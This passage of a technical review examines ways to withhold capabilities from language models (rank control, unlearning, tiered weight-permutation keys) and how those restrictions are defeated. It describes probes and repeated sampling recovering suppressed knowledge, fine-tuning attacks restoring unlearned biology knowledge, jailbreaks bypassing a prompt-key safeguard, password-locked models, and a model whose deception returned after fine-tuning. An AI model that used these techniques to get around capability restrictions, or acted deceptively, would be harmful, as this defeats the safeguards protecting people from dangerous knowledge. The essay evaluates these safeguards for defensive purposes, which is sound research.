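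Vanagas and colleagues also tested whether masking could be detected from the model's answers alone. They reasoned that adding a second restriction might bring back masked knowledge but not removed knowledge. They therefore predicted, and registered in advance, that profiles with larger masking gaps would lose more of their suppression when combined with others. Across 13 profiles, the rank correlation between masking gap and lost suppression was 0.88 on the search questions but −0.39 on the held-out ones, where it was not statistically significant. The first result came from reusing questions that had already been used to choose the profiles and train the probes. They report that the prediction failed.

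### What a linear probe can miss

A probe's success is stronger evidence that information is present than its failure is that the information is absent. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) treats a linear probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the information in the internal state, provided researchers compare it with a suitable baseline. Suppose the state holds two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is "true" when they match. No straight line separates the matching pairs from the others, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four pairs correctly, while a slightly more flexible classifier gets all four right. A probe can also fail because the information is in an earlier layer or at another token.

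The form of the question also matters. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, further training meant to make a finished model forget chosen material. They attached a copy of the model's output layer to each internal layer, trained the copies to write out answers to 80% of the forgotten questions, and tested them on the other 20%.

The unlearning method RMU had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology to 31.2%, and earlier linear probes had found little knowledge left. The new probes recovered substantially more. In a separate test on news articles, an unlearned Llama-2 model gave 2004 as the year of a party, while a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

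The new probe is linear, like the older ones, so its advantage doesn't come from reading more complicated patterns. It generates whole answers word by word, whereas the older probes chose among four options at one position. Disturbing the order of the four options can defeat a multiple-choice probe. The new probe could also have learned something about the subject from training on 80% of the questions, so the fairest baseline would be the same probe on a model that never learned the material.

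Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's outputs can reveal nothing about a fact that its internal state still holds. The output layer gives every possible next token a score V, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + …).

Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e⁵, so the probabilities stay the same. If moving the internal state in some direction raises all the scores equally, the output doesn't change. A fact recorded along that direction would be fully present in the state but undetectable from the replies. The proof shows that this is possible, and the probes are evidence that something similar happens.

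Other recent studies also suggest that unlearning can hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe could still recover a forgotten class from image classifiers that never named it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), pushing the model's internal state in a suitable direction recovered over half of the performance lost on the forgotten English material.

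These results may not carry over fully to rank control. Unlearning trains a model not to give certain answers, and *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes how this can create neurons that suppress knowledge without removing it. Lowering the rank adds no such neurons, and nested training rewards correct answers at every level. Still, Rauba and colleagues used linear probes, as did Vanagas and colleagues, and probes of this kind missed knowledge in the RMU model.

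### Repeated attempts

A customer who can't probe the model can still prompt it repeatedly. Even at a low rank, any reply has some probability p, so repeated attempts remain a risk unless p becomes very small. Rauba and colleagues deny this in an appendix, but they acknowledge in their impact statement that adaptive prompting may recover a suppressed capability.

When a lower level cuts p from 2% to 0.01%, an attacker needs about 200 times as many attempts on average. This reduction is valuable if the provider also limits how often a customer can ask.

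How far p falls depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a useful reply needs ten correct steps, and the model gets each one right independently, with a probability equal to its multiple-choice accuracy. The biology profile lowers that accuracy from 65.1% to 61.3%, which cuts the chance of ten correct steps from about 1.4% to 0.75%. An attacker would need less than twice as many attempts as without the profile. If a profile lowered accuracy to 30%, the chance would be about 6 in a million, and an attacker would need over 2,000 times as many.

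The parts of a real answer are not that independent. *Leak@k* (2025) describes how a model that happens to produce the first token of a sensitive answer becomes much more confident about the tokens that follow. An attacker can also ask about each step separately, though they still need some way to recognise a correct answer.

Many evaluations miss this risk because they use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives one fixed answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites work by Scholten and colleagues in which ordinary random sampling recovered most of the knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned.

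Reisizadeh and colleagues measured the effect on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. Before unlearning, the model scored 26.7 with one answer and 84.3 with 64 samples. NPO, a common unlearning method, cut the single-answer score by 30%, to 18.6, but the 64-sample score by only 10%, to 75.9.

The 64-sample scores probably overstate what the models know, because each extra sample is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong reply. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of replies, a model that knew nothing would have at least one of 64 replies accepted 73% of the time. RMU scored 96.7 with 64 samples, higher than the model before unlearning, and remaining knowledge alone can't easily explain that. A test that allows repeated attempts therefore needs to give a model that never learned the subject the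 same number of attempts, for comparison.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model to defeat their probes. In their introduction, they claim perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples. But in their results table, the scores are 13.0 for one answer and 73.7 for 64 samples, which is only 13% below the original model. Based on the table, training against probes helps a little but is far from removing the knowledge.

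### A theorem about least privilege

Rauba and colleagues say that least-privilege models should go as far as "fundamental limits permit", and cite a proof about such limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) considers a person who wants a company to perform one task on their data, such as checking their identity from a photograph. The person sends features computed from the photograph instead of the photograph itself. These features should let the company do the task without learning anything else, such as the person's race.

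Call the features Z, the correct result of the task Y, and any other attribute S. The features satisfy least privilege with parameter γ if, for every possible S,

(chance of guessing S from Z and Y) / (chance of guessing S from Y alone) ≤ 2^γ.

The comparison starts from Y because the company has to learn the result anyway. One way to measure the features' usefulness is

log₂[(accuracy on the task using Z) / (accuracy of the best guess without Z)].

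Stadler and colleagues prove that usefulness can't exceed γ if every result has a nonzero probability for every input. Suppose the features raise accuracy on the task from 50% to 80%. Their usefulness is log₂ 1.6, or about 0.68, so γ must be at least 0.68. The company can then guess some other attribute up to about 1.6 times as often as from the result alone.

The assumption fits subjective or noisy labels, such as whether a face is smiling. If the input determines the result exactly, the person can send just the result, and nothing else leaks.

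In experiments on photographs of faces, the features for every task revealed at least one other attribute more strongly than they helped with the task. When Stadler and colleagues trained the features to hide the attribute that leaked most, another leaked instead.

The theorem doesn't rule out withholding a subject from a language model's users, for two reasons. First, it concerns information about a person's input that the company reads from the features, whereas a provider who withholds virology is protecting knowledge in the weights from someone who sees only replies. Second, it covers every possible attribute at once. Stadler and colleagues note that hiding a single chosen attribute is sometimes possible, and a provider usually has only a short list of subjects to withhold.

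Their result is more relevant to the stricter aim of giving each user only what a task needs, as in Hernandez's proposal to restrict everything outside an approved list. Even there it is only an analogy, because nobody has proved a matching theorem for knowledge stored in weights. But the photograph experiments suggest that, as a precaution, a profile should be tested on subjects beyond those it was designed to withhold or preserve.

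## Releasing the weights of a rank-controlled model

A reduced level protects a subject only while the provider decides how many factors the model uses. Once someone else has the weights, the protection depends on which factors they have. A developer could publish all the factors, publish only those a reduced level needs, or publish none and rely on the files not being stolen.

### When all the factors are public

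Anyone who has all the factors can run the model at its full level. In Rauba and colleagues' design, the highest setting gives the adapted model's complete capability by definition, so the holder can reach it by changing the setting, without any training or special skill. A developer could publish software that fixes Qwen's rank at 56, but the download would still include pairs 57 to 896, and other software could use them.

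El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, propose a different kind of access control, meant for published models. They point out that rank control assumes the provider runs the model, so no experiment is needed to confirm their statement that it "offers no protection if the weights are released".

Both rank-control papers describe a related weakness. Rauba and colleagues write that fine-tuning may recover suppressed capabilities, and that setting a level is not a safety solution in itself. Vanagas and colleagues say that their method "does not withstand weight adaptation", so their guarantees cover only users who cannot alter the weights. A full release is a bigger problem than these warnings suggest, because the holder can recover the suppressed capabilities without fine-tuning.

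### When the provider keeps the weights

If the provider doesn't release the weights, the control works until someone steals or leaks them. Even the servers that answer anonymous customers store the factors for the full level, so a thief needs to break into only one of them. A provider with separate weak and strong models could keep the strong one on fewer, better-guarded machines.

Nested factors allow a similar precaution. The lower-level model consists of the first pairs of each matrix, so the provider could put only those on the servers for ordinary customers. A thief who broke into one of these servers would get only the reduced model. But the provider could no longer switch levels between requests on a single server, which is one of the design's main advantages.

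A provider that lets customers fine-tune the reduced model faces a milder version of the problem. Customers can try to teach the model the withheld subject, as someone who downloaded the weights could, but the provider can still inspect their training data.

### When only the lower-level factors are public

Publishing a reduced model is technically easy. The last step of FlexRank, Zaccone and colleagues' method, uses the shared weights and a size limit to produce a smaller model that runs on its own. Someone who downloads this model can't switch the missing factors back on, because the file doesn't contain their values.

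Someone who has the weights can still train the model. Training can adapt the remaining factors to partly replace the deleted ones. It's also possible to add new factors, so the reduced rank isn't permanent. How well the release protects a subject depends on how much the deletion removed and how much training it takes to restore it.

The profiles that Vanagas and colleagues found for single subjects delete very little. Their biology profile removes 4,096 ranks from Qwen3-1.7B. They don't state the maximum rank of each matrix, but 2,048 fits their totals: the biology, cyber and chemistry profiles remove 2, 2.25 and 2.8 times that number, within rounding. With 84 adjustable matrices, the share removed is

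4,096 / (84 × 2,048) = 4,096 / 172,032 ≈ 2.4%.

A developer who published this reduced model would release 80 of the 84 matrices complete, the other four at half their rank on average, and all of the attention matrices.

The released weights would still contain most of the model's biology knowledge, since held-out accuracy falls by only 3.8 points under this profile. Even all three profiles combined remove only 12,390 ranks, or 7.2% of the total.

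A uniformly low level deletes far more. A sixteenth of full rank removes 94% of the ranks in the adjustable matrices. This cut applies to every subject, so the developer would be publishing a generally weaker model. The model can still keep much of its ability, as Llama did at this rank.

A literature search found no experiment in which someone deleted a nested model's upper factors to withhold a subject and then tried to train it back in. The closest result on a nested model is Zaccone and colleagues' code-writing test, in which a model cut to 60% of its parameters still did very poorly after some fine-tuning at that size. The effect of a large deletion can therefore survive some retraining. But they were trying to make the model smaller, and the test does not show how well a determined attacker would have done with data chosen to restore the lost ability.

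### Retraining after low-rank compression

Engineers who compress models do almost the same thing as a developer who deletes upper factors. They factor the weight matrices, discard the less important terms and briefly retrain the model to recover lost performance.

In an early example, *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) truncated all eight convolution layers of an image classifier so heavily that it was about as accurate as an untrained one. After a few epochs of training (passes through the training data), it was back at its original accuracy. The same happened in a network without connections that skip layers, so those connections can't be the whole explanation. The truncation left the last, fully connected layers intact, which may have preserved some knowledge. An untrained network also improves quickly in its first few epochs, so a fast recovery does not prove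 that the knowledge survived the truncation.

Shao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Functional Structure of Post-Compression Recovery in Low-Rank LLMs*, studied recovery in much larger language models. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base with six low-rank methods, keeping 80% or 60% of the model. They then gave every compressed model the same 384 training updates on C4, a collection of general web text.

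Their retraining was deliberately limited. If a compressed matrix is BA, they froze both factors and trained only a small correction between them:

new matrix = B(I + PQ)A,

where I is the identity matrix and P and Q are thin trainable matrices. Every output is still a weighted sum of the columns of B, so this training can't restore an output direction that compression removed. Take the small layer used earlier to explain nested factors, cut to rank 1. Its output would remain a multiple of (1, 0) no matter how long the training lasted. Any improvement therefore comes from better use of the directions that are left. A person who downloaded a reduced model would face no such restriction, so these results probably understate what free retraining could achieve.

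Shao and colleagues tested the models on seven multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense and elementary science. The gaps between compression methods often changed during retraining, and sometimes a method that led before retraining fell behind afterwards. Accuracy straight after a deletion is therefore a poor guide to how well the deletion will last. Of two reduced models with equally low biology scores, one might recover much faster when retrained.

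They also looked for a warning sign that a developer could measure in advance. They calculated how strongly the loss responds to a small rescaling of each module's outputs, in both the compressed and the original model, and combined the differences into a single number. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between this number and the loss later regained was 1.00 and 0.89 in Llama, and 0.77 and 0.83 in Qwen. Six methods is a very small sample, and correlations as high as those in Qwen would arise by chance more than 5% of the time. A badly damaged model also has more loss to regain, which could account for some of the correlation.

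Shao and colleagues also found that training a single MLP changed the responses of attention and MLP modules they had not trained. Someone trying to restore the model's ability in a subject might therefore not need to repair the particular matrices that the developer cut.

This evidence applies better to general ability than to specialised facts. Nearly any web page gives a model practice in grammar and common sense, but very few contain advanced virology. General retraining might restore knowledge of virology that a deletion only made less reliable, but 384 updates on web text are unlikely to bring back facts that are gone.

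Pruning deletes parts of a network, and *PASER* (2025) presents a method for choosing the data used to retrain pruned models. According to the paper, capabilities that pruning has weakened respond well to suitable data, but those whose pathways it has effectively removed improve little, whatever the data. That resistance to retraining is the best argument for releasing a reduced model. However, the biology profile seems to have weakened the model's biology capability rather than removed it, since a linear probe could still read the answers in the last layer.

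A model cut to a low rank can also relearn more than one might expect. Rauba and van der Schaar trained small image classifiers separately at low ranks, and these did much better than the one they cut to the same ranks, so the cut classifier could have done better with suitable training. Nested training uses some of that spare capacity by preparing the model for low ranks. Still, a language model with four matrices at half their rank would have plenty left to relearn a few thousand facts about biology.

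### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning provides more direct evidence about dangerous subjects, because researchers have often tried to reverse it. Vanagas and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger (2025) and Łucki and colleagues (2025) among the studies showing that unlearning tends to suppress knowledge, which fine-tuning can recover. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the two tests that Łucki and colleagues used. One fine-tunes the model on 10 examples of the unlearned material. The other uses 1,000 examples of other material. These carry little information about the withheld subject, so if training on them restores the model's knowledge of that subject, most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

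Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of training steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. Developers of new defences often claim resistance to thousands of examples or more, but the best have lasted only several hundred steps in independent tests. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the difficulty of getting suitable training data would hold attackers back.

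In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers took models that had unlearned dangerous biology, fine-tuned them on part of the WMDP biology questions, and tested them on the rest. They tried many learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. When they tried enough rates, none of the unlearning methods prevented relearning. At very low rates, training had not converged after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only those rates could have wrongly concluded that the unlearning was secure.

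*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a family of unlearning methods that disturb the model's internal state. Fine-tuning on a small number of samples about the withheld subject fully restored the knowledge, while fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not. Fine-tuning on biology samples also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and fine-tuning on cybersecurity samples restored biology knowledge. Biology samples teach a model almost nothing about hacking, so the fine-tuning had probably removed a block on both subjects.

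Behaviour can return just as suddenly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained not to deceive and then hardened against relearning. After fine-tuning on ten pairs of prompts and deceptive replies, it was deceptive in 2% to 3% of test cases, and after twenty-five pairs, in 88%. A developer who had stopped testing at ten pairs would have thought the defence worked. Restoring a behaviour is probably easier than restoring a body of facts, so these results are a poor guide to how many examples it would take to recover knowledge of virology.

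*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), an older paper, compared relearning an ability with learning it for the first time. Researchers fine-tuned a model until it could no longer write stories with a twist, then trained it to write them again. It needed fewer samples than a control model and ended with a lower loss. The first round of fine-tuning had hidden the ability but left most of what it depended on intact.

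These results may underestimate how well deleting factors works, because deletion removes weights from the file, while unlearning keeps them all there. If a fact was stored only in the deleted factor pairs, whoever holds the file has to teach the model that fact again.

However, nested training pushes knowledge into the early pairs, which the released file would contain. The biology profile also removes less of its subject than successful unlearning does. A model released at that profile would probably be at least as easy to restore as one that has undergone unlearning. A model released at a sixteenth of its rank might be harder to restore, but it would also lack much besides the withheld subject.

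Accuracy that returns after fine-tuning doesn't always come from hidden knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports on relearning attacks against four models, each unlearned in several ways. Models unlearned with the methods that looked best before the attack regained the most accuracy.

In one case, the unlearning had wrecked the whole model, leaving its accuracy on general questions at 26%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the withheld subject by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%, so at least some of the gain on the withheld subject came from repairing the model as a whole. On Llama-3.1-8B, all three wrecked versions stayed broken and regained at most 1.2 points.

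A similar problem could affect any test of a reduced nested model. The biology profile raises perplexity by 9%, so fine-tuning could improve biology scores merely by making the model more fluent.

### Tampering without training

People who hold a model's weights can sometimes get harmful responses from it without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study, tested three open-weight models. One was Qwen3.5-9B, another had safety built into its original training, and the third was a small Llama model with a safeguard meant to ruin it if anyone fine-tuned it for harm. Changing only the prompts or the models' internal states while they were running substantially increased harmful responses, even in the models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The study recommends that before releasing a model, developers test it against changes to its prompts, internal states and weights.

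The result applies only partly to deleted factors. The study measured whether models would give harmful answers, which depends on their tendency to refuse as well as their knowledge. No prompt can restore a deleted factor. But if a profile has only masked the model's knowledge of a subject, someone who can alter the model's internal state might be able to recover that knowledge without any training.

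Outside documents can also make up for knowledge that a developer has withheld from a model. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had never learned about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer.

### What a fair release test would measure

A fair test would plot accuracy on the withheld subject against the amount of training an attacker does, both for the released model and for a comparison model that never had the knowledge. Training can teach any model new facts, so without the comparison a tester can't tell whether the attacker recovered old knowledge or added new knowledge.

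*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies this standard to unlearning, comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the material to be forgotten. Harmless fine-tuning often brings that material back in an unlearned model, but it should not make the material appear in the retrained one.

The table shows what the results of such a test might look like. The numbers are invented.

| Training examples | Reduced model, biology | Model that never learned biology, biology | Reduced model, history |
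|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 50% | 56% |

With 100 examples, the reduced model gains 20 points in biology. The comparison model gains 4 points from the same examples, so about 16 points came from knowledge that the deletion had left behind. The comparison model needs 10,000 examples to reach 50%, so an attacker who starts from the reduced model needs only 1% as many examples as someone teaching the subject from scratch. If the deletion had removed all the biology knowledge, the two biology columns would be about the same.

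The history column is a check for improvement outside biology. If history had also risen by 20 points, much of the biology gain would probably have come from repairing general damage to the model.

Several details of the test could change the answer:

- **Test questions.** They should cover facts that were not in the attacker's training data. Otherwise a model can score well by memorising what it has just read.
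- **Starting accuracy.** Two releases are hard to compare if one starts at 30% and the other at 45%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving the model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking each saved version, and comparing versions that started with nearly the same accuracy.
- **Strength of the attack.** The tester should try many training settings and report the most successful, since a real attacker would do the same.
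- **Unit of cost.** Steps, examples, computing time and human effort can rank defences differently, so the test should report more than one.

Tests like this are rare even for ordinary open-weight models. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had tested it with adversarial fine-tuning before release and published the results.

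The comparison model takes the most compute because it normally requires a second training run on data without the subject. Using invented facts would reduce that compute. El Feghali and colleagues test their own method with 400 made-up biographies. They fine-tune on half of them, test on the other half, and include a starting model that was not trained on any. For a nested model, researchers could train an ordinary model on the biographies, apply nested training and delete the upper factors. The comparison model would go through the same steps without the biographies. Facts added this late may be stored differently from those learned in the original training, so the result would be only a rough guide to real subjects.

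Nested training of Qwen3-1.7B took Vanagas and colleagues 23 GPU-hours, so a university group could run such an experiment, but the published profiles would be of little use for it. The biology profile's effect is only about twice the sampling error on the held-out questions, so an attacker would have hardly any lost performance to recover. Researchers would first need a reduced model that scores close to chance on one subject and normally on the rest, and none of the published profiles does this.

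## A secret rearrangement of released weights

Rank control fails on release because anyone with the file can choose the setting that gives full capability. A developer could instead publish all the weights and keep the setting secret. El Feghali and colleagues proposed this in June 2026 and called it Tiered Language Models (TLMs). As downloaded, a TLM runs as an ordinary model without the restricted capabilities. Authorised users also receive a key, a secret list of swaps that moves some of the weights to other places in the network. The rearranged network is a second model, made of the same numbers, that has the restricted capabilities.

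### Passwords in the prompt

Earlier designs put the secret in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They wanted to find out whether people who test models for dangerous abilities could bring out hidden ones, and did not intend the password as a safeguard.

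Fine-tuning on correct answers, without the password, usually restored most of the locked ability. One example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while the multiple-choice questions of MMLU took a few hundred. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password.

Greenblatt and colleagues had added these locks to finished models, which may have made the locks shallow. To check this, they trained tiny models of 18 million weights with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the number of examples needed was still small.

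*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard in which the model gives restricted answers only to users who include a secret "SUDO key" in the prompt. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, tested the method again on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Without the key, direct requests got restricted medical answers 0.27% of the time, but requests that used a jailbreak got them 46% of the time. After further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the model's accuracy at separating authorised from unauthorised requests fell from 93% to 72%.

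In both designs, every user runs the network that contains the restricted ability, and only a learned check on the prompt blocks its use. A little training can remove that check. A TLM doesn't rely on such a check, because a user without the key runs a different network.

### What the key swaps

A key contains two kinds of swap, both of which move weights without changing their values. One exchanges two attention heads, the parallel units that split up a block's attention calculation. The other exchanges two MLP neurons, along with the weights into and out of each.

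Every swap pairs units from different blocks. A block adds up the contributions of its neurons, so exchanging two neurons within one block would not change its output.

Take a toy network of three blocks with two neurons each, and leave out attention and the non-linear functions. The internal state is a single number, and each neuron adds a fixed multiple of the number that enters its block. The key has two swaps:

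1. Exchange the first neuron of block 1 with the second neuron of block 2.
2. Exchange the second neuron of block 1 with the first neuron of block 3.

| Arrangement | Multiples in block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | 4 × 5 × 7 = 140 |
| First swap only | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6 × 3 × 7 = 126 |
| Both swaps (keyed) | 3, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 |

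In the public arrangement, block 1 turns its input x into x + 1x + 2x = 4x, and the other blocks work the same way. The keyed network uses the same six numbers but gives a different answer. Someone with half of the key gets a third answer. Applying the whole key a second time restores the public arrangement.

The number of possible keys grows very quickly. With N units and k swaps, it is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!).

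The toy network has 6 neurons and 2 swaps, which gives 45 possible keys, including some useless ones that swap neurons within a block. In a timing test by El Feghali and colleagues, the key for a model with 180 million weights had 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps, so there were far too many possible keys to try one by one.

They say their keys cover about 5% of the model's parameters. A later model card from the same research group, McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, gives the figure as 5% of the attention heads and MLP neurons instead. That would be a smaller share of the parameters, because small models hold many of their weights in the tables that turn tokens into vectors.

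*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) had already described how to hide one network inside another by rearranging weights. In its method, TrojanNet, a carrier network does a public task, and the same weights in a secret arrangement do another. Both tasks are trained together by adding their losses. A short key, a few hundred bits or even a memorable password, can generate the whole rearrangement. TrojanNet was meant as a warning about covert models, and its hidden networks processed images. El Feghali and colleagues adapted the technique to language models and changed the training to keep the two models separate.

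### Why a finished model cannot take a key

A developer can't scramble 5% of an existing model without damaging it, because each block has learned to work with the outputs of the blocks before it. El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps to Qwen3-8B, an already trained model with 8 billion parameters. With 5% of the parameters swapped, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Guessing on the standard four-option test would score about 25%, so the model lost almost half of its margin above chance.

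Fine-tuning doesn't fully repair the damage from rearranging an ordinary model's weights. Researchers applied a key to such a model, with 180 million weights, and then trained the moved weights on Spanish. Its loss on English text started above 5, a perplexity of about 150 or more, compared with about 23 for the keyed arrangement of a TLM of the same size after its original training. The model never caught up with the TLM. The developer therefore has to choose the key before training starts.

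### Joint pretraining

In the first stage, the model learns to work in both arrangements on the same public text, which was English web pages in these experiments. Each full training step runs the model once in the public arrangement and once in the keyed one. The losses of the two runs then change the weights according to two rules:

- **Swappable weights**, which the key moves, follow the gradient of the keyed loss alone.
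- **All other weights** follow 0.5 × (gradient of the public loss) + 0.5 × (gradient of the keyed loss).

Training never adjusts the swappable weights to improve the public model, so the public model can improve only through changes to the other 95% or so of its weights. It learns to rely less on the swappable weights and to work with whatever values they have. This prepares it for the second stage, when those values change again.

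After the first stage, both arrangements are competent English models, and neither contains anything secret. Both were given the start of a tomato sauce recipe. The public arrangement's continuation added lemon juice, and the keyed arrangement's added tomato paste and olive oil.

Running both arrangements at every training step roughly doubles the computation. The main 180M and 650M models (with 180 and 650 million weights) were trained this way. El Feghali and colleagues also trained several 180M models with the keyed run only once every f steps, which adds about 100/f per cent to the computation, or 5% at f = 20. At this setting, the keyed model was almost as good as with a keyed run at every step, and the public model was unaffected.

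The 5% overhead doesn't include extra training steps. The public part of a 180M TLM needed about 6% more of them to match an ordinary model trained on the same text. If the two overheads multiply, matching an ordinary model's quality would add about 11% in total. Nobody has measured either overhead at the size of a commercial model.

### Private fine-tuning

The second stage teaches the restricted material to the keyed model. It freezes all the weights that the key doesn't move and trains the swappable ones to minimise

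L = L_private + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model after).

L_private is the keyed model's ordinary next-token loss on the private data. Reducing this loss teaches the restricted capability.

The second term is needed because the public model contains the same swappable weights in other positions, so every change to them affects it too. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the public model's predictions have moved from those of a saved copy. For one token it is

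the sum over possible next tokens i of p(i) × ln[p(i) / q(i)],

where p is the saved copy's probability and q is the current one. Suppose the copy gave two words a probability of 0.5 each and the public model now gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, this adds 0.002 to the loss. Training will accept the change if it lowers the private loss by more than that.

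A lower β lets the keyed model learn more and the public model drift further. The single-key experiments also included a small penalty on the swappable weights to stop them growing out of control.

The formula measures drift only on public text, so it penalises a public model that gets worse at English but not one that gets better at Spanish. Training does not directly require the private material to stay out of the public model, so testing is needed to find out whether it does.

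### What the two models could do

Models this small can't hold realistic dangerous knowledge, so El Feghali and colleagues used three harmless substitutes.

| Private material | Size of model | Keyed model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650M | Loss on Spanish falls steadily | No improvement on Spanish |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers | 650M | Win rate rises from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate falls to about 15% |
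| Biographies of 400 invented people | 180M | Recalls every fact tested | Recalls none |

The separation between the keyed and public models was clear in Spanish, although the keyed model's Spanish was weak. Given the prompt "La capital de España es" (the capital of Spain is), the keyed model wrote that the capital was one of the cities of the province of Madrid, while the public model repeated fragments of the prompt. Portuguese gave nearly the same curves as Spanish.

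A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers to a standard set of instructions, but the paper doesn't specify what they were compared against. The win rates for both arrangements start near 50% and end near 85% for the keyed model and 15% for the public one, as they would if the two were compared with each other. In that case, the public model's fall to 15% shows only that the keyed model overtook it, not that it got worse. An 85% win rate over a model that has never learned to follow instructions is modest, but it does show that the new behaviour stayed in the keyed arrangement.

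The biographies are the most exact test. Each invented person has an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, stated in four sentences. Training used all 24 orders of the sentences, making 9,600 texts. El Feghali and colleagues then gave the model three of the sentences about a person and asked for the detail in the fourth, counting only exact matches as correct. The model couldn't infer a salary of $83,472 from general knowledge, so a correct answer has to come from memory.

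Hiding the material hardly limited how well the keyed model learned it. On Spanish, it reached about the same final loss as an ordinary 180M model trained on the same data by updating the same share of its weights.

All three cases add something the public model never had and remove nothing from it. If the public training text already contains a lot of virology, the model will learn it in both arrangements, and the key will protect only what the second stage adds. A developer would have to filter virology out of the public data first, and the protection would depend on that filter as much as on the key.

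### A key or an adapter

A developer could get a similar division by publishing an ordinary model and giving authorised users a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. El Feghali and colleagues found that an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model learned Spanish about as well as their keyed 180M model, and used that as the standard for comparing sizes.

| Model | Adapter | Key, in the most compact form | Ratio |
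|---|---|---|---|
| 180M | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650M | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 100B | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |

The key is smaller because it lists positions rather than weights. The figures are theoretical minimums, and the actual files are larger. The last row is a projection because nobody has trained a TLM with 100 billion weights.

A smaller file is more convenient but doesn't make the restricted capability safer, and a 1.9 GiB adapter is already easy to send to an approved laboratory. The adapter also holds the restricted capability itself, so people who download only the base model have nothing hidden to extract. With a TLM, every download contains the restricted material, protected only by the key.

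El Feghali and colleagues give two other reasons for preferring a key. Serving many adapters is awkward because software has to load, schedule and batch them separately, whereas their method uses one set of weights. Applying a key is also fast, taking about 1 millisecond on the 180M model and 41 milliseconds on a 30-billion-weight model, though the current software rewrites parts of the model in memory each time.

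They also object, less convincingly, that hiding adapter weights goes against open science and prevents outside research on the hidden part. Researchers without the key would have every number in the keyed model but could not run it, so they could not study its behavior either.

### Several keys in one model

The method can also support several access levels. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180M model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the parameters. A first-tier user applies key 1, a second-tier user applies keys 1 and 2, and a third-tier user applies all three.

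During pretraining, the keyed run rotates among the three tiers. Fine-tuning then adds one language at a time: German to the first tier, Turkish to the second and Spanish to the third. The loss for each new tier has three parts. The first is the ordinary loss on the new language. The second keeps all the arrangements close to their original behaviour on public text. The third keeps every earlier tier close to its own predictions in its own language, so that teaching Turkish doesn't erase German.

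Each tier learned its language and kept it through the later stages. The loss on public text varied by less than 0.005, compared with a gap of 0.34 between the 180M and 650M models.

The additional protection makes training slower. Teaching the three languages took about 27.5 hours on eight GPUs. Teaching a two-tier model one language with the same amount of text took about 2.5 hours. Three such runs would have taken about 7.5 hours, so training the tiers in sequence took nearly four times as long.

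Tiered access also can't support every policy, because each tier includes the ones below it. The third-tier user, for example, gets Turkish and German along with Spanish. A provider who wants to give one laboratory virology without chemistry and another the reverse would need independent keys, which El Feghali and colleagues didn't test. The number of tiers is also fixed, because each key has to be part of the original training.

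### Attacks without the key

El Feghali and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker on released weights. The first had half of the biographies but no key, and fine-tuned the whole public model on that half to see whether this would recover the other 200 biographies, which the keyed model had memorised.

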